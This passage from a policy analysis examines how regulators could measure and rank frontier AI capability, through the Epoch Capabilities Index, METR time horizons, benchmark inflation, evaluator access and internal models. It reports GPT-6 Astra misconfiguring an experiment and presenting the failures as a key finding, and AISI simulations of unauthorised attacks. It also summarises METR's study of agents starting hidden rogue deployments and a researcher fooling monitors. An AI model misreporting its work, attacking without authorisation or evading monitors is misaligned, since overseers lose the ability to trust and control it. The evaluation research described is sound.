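The equation above needs a result from every model on every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains, can compare models that have taken different ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying formula:

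score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The formula resembles ones from item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who took different tests. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results at once. The original study had 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

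Suppose two models have capabilities of 2.5 and 2.7, and α is 3. On a benchmark of difficulty 2.0, the formula predicts scores of 82% and 89%, a gap that testers would probably notice. At difficulty 1.0, it predicts 98.9% and 99.4%, and a few badly worded questions could hide the difference. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off for test designers. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is sensitive over a narrow range of capability. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range but gives noisier results at each level.

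Only differences on the scale are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged. Stretching the scale while shrinking α to match also leaves them unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. On this scale, it finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. A rule with a margin of 10 points would then cover every model that scored at least 164.

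But an unchanged model's score can still move. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, and it warns that this may slightly alter the scores of models with no new data. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when it first took the lead, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by November. That three-point rise equals over two months of progress at the recent rate. A regulator could prevent surprises by freezing the scores for a few months at a time, much as Kumar and Manning suggest for compute.

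The scores also have a margin of error. In March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record with 144.6 points and a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3. OpenAI's o3 followed in April with 147.1 and an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The intervals overlap, so o3 may not have been more capable. Since November 2026, Epoch AI has also calculated the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues put it at 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. The drafters of a rule would need to say whether 72% is enough, which it wouldn't be if Anthropic's "clear evidence" of a lead means being 95% sure.

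Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a general score. A model that outsiders can't test will usually have no benchmark results unless its developer publishes them.

### Anthropic's index and the Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic calculates a similar index for its own models, using both public and internal benchmarks. Its numbers look like Epoch AI's, but the two scales are not comparable because different sets of tests produce different estimates. Outsiders can't rerun the internal tests, and a company may tune its models, even unintentionally, to the tests its staff use every day.

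Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. On Anthropic's chart, the company's best score rose from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to about 161 for Mythos Preview. To see whether progress had sped up, Anthropic fitted one trend up to a chosen model and another after it. If the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it comes one model later, at Opus 4.6, the pace rises 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The second estimate depends on the single two-month gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the new trend would have been roughly half as steep.

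Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 gives a more useful figure, placing Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of that trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the trend. The writer Ramez Naam tried to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive jump, but he reportedly used a Claude model for the conversion, and at least one of his converted scores does not match Epoch AI's own.

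Everyone in this dispute accepts that Mythos Preview was the best model Anthropic had announced, but they disagree about how far ahead it was, and a rule of the form T = F − m depends on that distance. Anthropic's index can rank Anthropic's models, but a regulator could use it as the reference for other companies only after testing their models on the same benchmarks.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, although the model may need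 far less time or far more.

A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score, and the two largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When the ECI was launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

The drawback of METR's time-horizon estimates is their wide intervals. The original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower end, or about three and a half doublings. At five ECI points per doubling, the interval spans 17 points, which is more than a year of progress.

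Estimates become so uncertain because the best models fail too few of the tasks. METR needs many tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, and very long tasks take a lot of work to create because somebody has to design each one and estimate how long a person would take. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, its horizon is longer than most of the tasks, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Time horizons are therefore least precise for the most capable models, which a frontier-relative rule uses as its reference.

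### Different leaders in different fields

An index treats capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and say they made it for simplicity. Data from Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest roughly how much such an index leaves out. Their first principal component accounted for 69% of the variation in scores, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. The leading models are all strong in general, so the differences between them may depend more on the other components.

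For example, when GPT-6 Astra first led the ECI, it scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. It also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering Lee gives Fable 5.1 the higher score, 167 to 164. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall in their benchmark but was weak at software engineering. Their 206 tasks cover 11 fields, such as chip design, biology and law. They left out others, such as government and real estate, to focus on fields where the most advanced AI is most valuable. That is a sensible aim for investors, but a regulator worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks would probably choose other fields.

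The choice of fields and weights can determine which model ranks first. Suppose model A is 6 points better than model B at mathematics and 3 points worse at software, and mathematics has weight w and software 1 − w. A ranks higher when 6w > 3(1 − w), that is, when mathematics has more than a third of the weight. B ranks higher when mathematics has less than a third, and neither ranking is wrong. A model is the most capable under every choice of weights only if no rival beats it in any field.

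A new version of an index can change how models rank. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) describes an independent index whose old version scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 and GPT-6 Astra at 61. The current version scored both at 53.

A rule could avoid choosing weights by using a separate reference for each field. Epoch AI already publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and it gives cybersecurity scores to some models that have too few results for a general score. Separate references suit rules about specific dangers, since a highly specialised model may do badly on the general index. But they also require more tests and thresholds, and create more ways to dispute the result.

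Benchmarks can also miss differences in how well models do ordinary work. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%. Their successors were roughly tied on the ECI, but in November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the work tasks and that neither met the standard for employees.

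The October round had only 11 tasks, so a few unusual ones could account for part of the gap. Still, 17 points is a large difference between two models that a regulator using the index would have treated as equals. One likely reason is that benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can train models intensively on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools.

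### Effort, tools and money

A model's rank also depends on elicitation. In the table that Hobbhahn and colleagues published, DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, came fifth. R1 did badly because it reasons at length and kept reaching the limit on how much text it could produce before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues spotted the problem and described the table as a proof of concept, but a regulator that missed the problem would have recorded one of the strongest models of early 2025 as one of the weakest. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in Epoch AI's October tests, when it was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

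Tools can have a large effect too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, to a standard a client would accept. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. But the later tests also gave the models better software for planning and carrying out their work, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone.

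Comparisons also depend on how much time and money each model may use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. That comparison is easy because the newer model scored higher and was faster, but often one model is better on a small budget and another on a large one. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* notes that two published cost comparisons of these models contradicted each other, because cost depends on the prompt, the effort setting and the surrounding software.

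Hobbhahn and colleagues would standardise how models are tested. Every model would answer the written questions without worked examples, and agents would have the same few basic tools. Their stated aim is to compare models rather than to find each one's best possible performance. A standard procedure is fairer and cheaper, but it can put a model like R1 at a disadvantage, and it will usually understate what a determined user could achieve. Regulators concerned with danger would want to measure that too. They could record each model's score at several budgets, but the rule would then have to specify which budget counts.

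### Why the top score tends to be too high

Even with fair tests, the highest score tends to overstate the frontier. Suppose five models all have a true capability of 160, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each score is right on average. But the regulator takes the highest of the five, which probably belongs to a model that was lucky. On average, the top score will be

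160 + 1.16 × 3 ≈ 163.5

The factor 1.16 is the average maximum of five draws from a standard normal distribution. The factor is 0.56 for two models and 1.54 for ten, so the bias grows as more developers catch up with the leaders.

If the reference is 3.5 points too high, which is three months of progress at 14 points a year, the rule exempts some models it should cover. Secrecy has the opposite effect because it makes the reference too low, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

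The bias is smaller when one model is clearly ahead or the measurements are more precise. Epoch AI's intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 imply errors of about 1.4 and 1 points. With errors that large, the top scorer among five equally capable models would score between 1.1 and 1.7 points too high. But statistical intervals don't account for problems such as training on the test questions. A regulator can remove most of the bias by choosing the leader on one set of tests and then measuring it on a fresh set, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second.

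### Inflated scores

Contamination is a source of systematic error. Test questions get into a model's training data, often with their answers, so the model can remember a solution without being able to work it out. Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks to be public if companies have to test their own models, but publication makes contamination more likely. They therefore propose forbidding training on the questions, looking for violations through statistical analysis and whistleblowers, and letting the authority keep some tests hidden. Hidden tests only partly solve the problem, because when a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question a tester submits.

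A developer can also inflate scores without seeing the questions. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) that companies may run benchmarks regularly during development to track progress. They are then likely to keep changes that raise the scores in the finished model, whether or not those changes help anyone outside the test. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a pupil for the SAT, the American college entrance test.

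Companies can also choose which results to publish. To limit the effect on its index, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad for the developer. But developers can still choose which models they submit to a leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, before it released Llama 4. Choosing the variant with the best score exploits the bias of the maximum. With errors of 3 points, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 6 points too high.

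Many benchmarks have faults. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* says that designers often build them without formally checking that they measure what they should, or do so consistently. Epoch AI has begun to review individual benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight in one batch, one passed, three were flawed and four came with too little information for a verdict. Such faults can raise or lower scores. For example, a wrong answer key lowers the score of a model that answers correctly.

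Score inflation matters most when it affects some models more than others. Developers have a reason to score high if they are seeking customers, but a reason to score low if they want to avoid being covered by a rule. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make these models look closer to the best closed ones than they are. Under a rule based on what is already available, like the export exemption of January 2025, this would set the reference too high, and the government could lift controls on a closed model that was stronger than anything foreign buyers could download.

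## Who measures, and what access they have

Tests can rank only the models that testers can run. Developers can run their own models at any stage, but everyone else needs the developer's permission, a legal power or a public release. The organizations that could identify the most capable model also differ in what they may publish and who funds them.

| Who measures | Models within reach | Power to compel access | What it may publish | Who pays |
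|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | All of their own, and rivals' released models | None over rivals | Any result, or none | The developer |
| CAISI (United States) | Released models, and unreleased ones by agreement | None of its own | Reports on named models, within its agreements | US government |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Released models, and unreleased ones by agreement | None | Reports on named models, within its agreements | UK government |
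| EU AI Office | Models on the EU market | Yes, backed by fines | Findings that don't reveal trade secrets | European Union |
| METR | Released models, and internal data by agreement | None | Its conclusions, after the company's redactions | Donors, with free usage from companies |
| Epoch AI | Mostly released models | None | Its own test results | Grants and commissions, some from developers |
| Public leaderboards | Released models, and others that developers submit | None | Scores and rankings | Varies, and some sell testing to developers |

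Developers learn about a new model first. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI announced that its preliminary tests could not rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety policy. But a developer cannot run its rivals' unreleased models, so it cannot establish that it is in the lead.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, needs a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. It can download and test open-weight models without asking, as it did in 2025 with three from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The US government has more leverage than CAISI's formal position suggests. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. If the administration can hold up a release,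 it can probably get whatever tests it wants first. That leverage is much weaker if the developer doesn't plan to sell the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2, in August.

Only the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has a statutory power to demand access. It can require a provider to open a model, including its source code, to evaluation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The scientific panel cannot demand information itself, but it can ask the Commission to request it. These powers are strong for products on the European market, but they probably don't extend to a model that a company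 keeps for its own research, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes such models.

Epoch AI and the public leaderboards have the least access to secret models, but outsiders can check much of their work by testing the same products. Evaluators working inside companies have the most access, but so far their results have been the hardest to repeat. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

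### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The clearest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, METR's team inside the company did roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews. It also reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic paid for the AI models METR used, mostly for data analysis.

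Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, computing budgets, and forecasts for a future model. It also shared the private version of its August Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models. METR could see when most employees had gained access to unreleased models, so it could place those models on the same timeline as the public ones. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. METR was therefore auditing Anthropic's measurements, and if Anthropic had tested a model badly, METR could have noticed only from the records.

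Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

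METR also disagreed with how Anthropic had described its progress in August. The public Risk Report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

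Anthropic's wording was defensible, given the direction in which it thought the estimate was off. But under Anthropic's policy, a factor of 2 is also the threshold at which progress counts as dramatically accelerated. An estimate of 1.97 is 1.5% below that threshold, and the uncertainty is many times larger than that gap. A regulator with only the public report would have recorded that Anthropic was below the threshold, but the private report would have shown that the estimate was too uncertain to tell.

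Readers of METR's own report have a similar problem. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on them, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

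Even METR staff had to rely on the public version if they weren't on the project. Cotra (2026) works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, and she notes that Anthropic had redacted the team's reasons for crediting most of the continuing acceleration to AI.

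Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. Describing which research methods work best would help competitors, and a reader who worries about the speed of AI development should not want Anthropic to publish that. The reason is weaker for withholding the evidence from a government, which isn't building a rival model, although a leak would do the same harm as publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that there would be no report without some redaction and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

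METR's independence also has limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

METR has criticised Anthropic anyway. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other things, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the claim because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It had no tests of its own for the unreleased models it assessed in the autumn.

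In October, Anthropic announced more permanent access for six METR researchers, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. In the assessment METR had begun in August, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Anthropic compares the new arrangement to banking regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, but METR, unlike a bank examiner, is there by invitation rather than by legal right.

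Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that this kind of access lets a company be accountable without publishing commercially sensitive facts about compute and training. That is reasonable for judging whether one company is managing its own risks, but identifying the most capable model also requires knowledge of the company's competitors, which METR's project was not designed to provide. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The second explanation is hard to check without similar access to those companies.

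### What a government tester can establish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cannot compel access to models, but it often tests them before release and publishes unflattering results. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

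In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it had no weak path deliberately left for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

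These results clearly separate GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in all 12 attempts, which doesn't show that they are equally capable, because a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Time and cost are more useful for comparing them. The median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. A regulator could reasonably conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking.

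AISI made a mistake in setting up the network that gave the models more initial access than it intended. If all three models had the same extra access, it probably didn't change their order, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure looks worse. The extra access matters more for OpenAI's "Critical" level, which is defined in absolute terms. One way to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal, and a model that starts with extra access has shown somewhat less than that. AISI nevertheless judged that the results support the "Critical" rating for both models.

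The mistake could also distort later comparisons. Suppose AISI corrects the network and a model from Anthropic then takes 20 hours on it. That model would look slower than GPT-6.2 Astra even if it were equally capable, because it had more work to do. AISI would have to retest the OpenAI models on the corrected network, but it may no longer have them in the same form. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November with the safeguards against hacking switched off, which required OpenAI's cooperation.

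AISI has also compared rival developers' models. On an earlier network, which takes 32 steps to break into completely, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A few weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI judged the two to be at a similar level. So few attempts could hardly support a finer comparison, since three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The number of attempts also varied, as some older models had only 5 with the largest computing budget, while the newer ones averaged 10.

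Open-weight models are easier for a government to test, and AISI can do so without anyone's permission. It has tracked how far they trail the frontier. The gap was 6 to 10 months in its internal tests in 2025 and smaller in later tests of hacking skills. An availability rule depends on this kind of gap, but AISI can measure it only against the closed models it has been able to test.

### One refusal is enough

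Ranking the leaders is harder than assessing one company because the frontier is a maximum. If seven developers have best models with capabilities C₁ to C₇, the frontier among them is

F = max(C₁, C₂, …, C₇)

If the seventh developer refuses to cooperate, a regulator learns only that F is at least as high as the best of the other six. Testing those six more carefully makes that lower limit more precise but gives no upper limit.

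Suppose the best of the six scores 169, and the regulator estimates the seventh at 165, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 points. The chance that the seventh developer has the best model is then 21%. If it does, its lead is 2.8 points on average, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. A coverage rule with a margin of 10 points would still work fairly well. A lead-dependent duty might not, because the regulator would have about a one-in-five chance of naming the wrong leader.

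The regulator could test the seventh developer's released models and treat their scores as a minimum, but it would have to avoid comparing them with other companies' internal models. Such comparisons can be misleading. Mowshowitz notes that in Anthropic's own figures, an estimate of how much the company's progress had accelerated rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included recent unreleased models. If METR had ranked those models against rivals' released products, Anthropic's openness would have made it look further ahead than it was. A fair ranking compares models at the same stage, on the same date and with similar computing budgets.

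The closest anyone has come to such access is the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. But the pilot assessed the risk from AI agents inside those companies rather than which company had the best model, and it left out xAI and every Chinese developer.

### Should CAISI write the definition?

Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI to develop a "dynamic definition" of frontier models in consultation with the private sector. The definition would be based on the capabilities relevant to the dangers these laws address, and would be updated regularly. One reason is consistency, since the EU and the American states already use different thresholds and Maldonado expects their definitions to diverge further. The other is speed, since California's law requires only an annual reassessment, by which time a definition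 would be 14 points out of date.

A definition from CAISI could also make American policy more predictable. ARI complains that the administration is already holding back models on unspecified criteria. If it is, developers would at least know from a published definition which models might be held back.

One objection rests on the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) infers that Congress must now get definitions right in the legislation itself instead of leaving them to agencies. That overstates the ruling, which still allows Congress to expressly authorize an agency to define a term. Maldonado's proposal could be drafted that way. Courts would still decide whether CAISI had stayed within its instructions, so Congress would need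 to specify fairly precisely which dangers count.

CAISI's capacity is a more practical worry. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposal to require CAISI evaluations before release. CAISI could not block a model under the proposal, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A definition that needs regular updating would require similar resources, and a short-staffed CAISI might rely on scores supplied by developers.

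A "dynamic" definition could mean that CAISI defines frontier models by specific abilities, such as breaking into a hardened network unaided, and revises the list as it learns more about the dangers. CAISI could then test each model against the list without knowing which model was best, and one company's refusal to allow testing would not affect the results for another's models. But Maldonado also wants the category to stay relatively small, so CAISI would have to raise the standard as the leading models improved, which again requires knowing how capable they are.

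LawAI, a legal research institute, compares a relative definition of frontier AI with the approval of generic drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a generic if its maker can show that it is sufficiently similar to a drug already approved. The maker needs samples of the approved drug to run the comparison, and some brand-name manufacturers refused to sell them. In 2019 Congress passed a law that lets generic companies sue for samples. If CAISI defined frontier AI relative to the best model, it would need a similar power to obtain access, including access to models that nobody is selling.

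## Models used only inside the companies that built them

A company may use a model for months before selling it, and it never sells some models. The most capable model will often be one that only its developer's staff can use. The effect of a frontier-relative rule therefore depends on how far these models are ahead of public ones and whether the law counts them.

### METR's work inside four companies

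Some of the best evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Between February 16 and March 16, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

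METR mainly wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence on capabilities, including six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's infrastructure. Where progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

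A model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, and a company's own monitoring may not be enough. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also withdraw without public notice any time before it approved its disclosures. Readers therefore can't tell whether a missing company, such as xAI, declined to take part, withdrew or was never invited.

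METR used the best internal models of four leading developers but published no ranking of them, because it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Avoiding comparisons may have been necessary to get competitors to take part, and METR depends on good relations with them.

### How far ahead the internal models were

The report does give a combined estimate, expressed as time horizons at a 50% and an 80% chance of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on METR's work, lists the report's figures as follows.

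| Chance of success | Best public models | Best internal models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 12 hours (5–61 hours) | Probably 16 hours or more |
| 80% | About 1.5 hours (50 minutes–2 hours 40 minutes) | Probably 3 to 4 hours |

Metavert also reports that time horizons have been doubling about every 129 days, so the gap can be converted into a lead in time:

lead in days = 129 × log₂(internal horizon / public horizon)

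The 50% horizons give a lead of 54 days, and the 80% horizons give 129 to 183 days, or roughly four to six months. The longer estimate is probably more accurate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a horizon listed as "16 hours or more" may be much longer than 16 hours, whereas 3 to 4 hours is well within the range METR can measure. The uncertainty is still large. The lead was only about three weeks if the public models were really at the top of their 80% interval and the internal ones at 3 hours, and nearly ten months if the public models were at the bottom and the internal ones at 4 hours.

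At a growth rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a lead of four to six months equals about 5 to 7 points. Claude Fable 5.2 set its record in November by a margin of only five points.

The size of the lead also depends on when companies release their models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and on May 8 METR published time horizons for an early version. They were about 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%, very close to the report's estimate for internal models two months earlier. By the time the report came out on May 19, the best disclosed model was therefore roughly as capable as the internal models it described, though the companies may well have had better ones by then.

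METR's regular list of time horizons leaves out models used only inside companies, because METR publishes a figure only once a model is public. METR warns readers not to treat the list as "a complete record of the most capable models", and the list also lacks figures for several public models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### What a model's results reveal

The public sometimes learns about an internal model from work done with it. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the American government had briefed, confirmed the result. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the centre's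 chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid".

This kind of confirmation is useful because it doesn't require access to the model. An expert can check a mathematical weakness without knowing how anyone found it. So a regulator could learn something about a secret model's ability even if its developer refused every test.

But the evidence is vague. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and the statement leaves open how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did. It also gives no number of attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

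1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300. A developer with the resources to keep trying can therefore get a spectacular result from a model that nearly always fails.

The statement doesn't show which company has the better model either, since both found weaknesses and neither gave dates. It also doesn't show that released models can't do the same work. Both companies test for cryptographic ability before release, so they would expect to find it first in an unreleased model. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial models against helping with new attacks of this kind, which suggests that they see some risk in those models too.

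Outsiders learned much more about Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave it to selected organisations and published detailed benchmark results. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its development, and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). But the company chose when to reveal this, and its staff had already been using the model by then.

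### When does a model begin to count?

A rule has to specify when the developer's duties for a new model begin and when that model begins to raise the threshold for everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum's definition already treats these two dates separately.

Here is an invented example. A coverage rule has a margin of 10 points. The best model on sale scores 170, so the threshold is 160, and the rule covers a small company's model that scores 165. A larger company then builds a model called X:

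- March 1: Training begins.
- May 1: A partly trained version scores 172.
- July 1: Training ends, and X scores 180.
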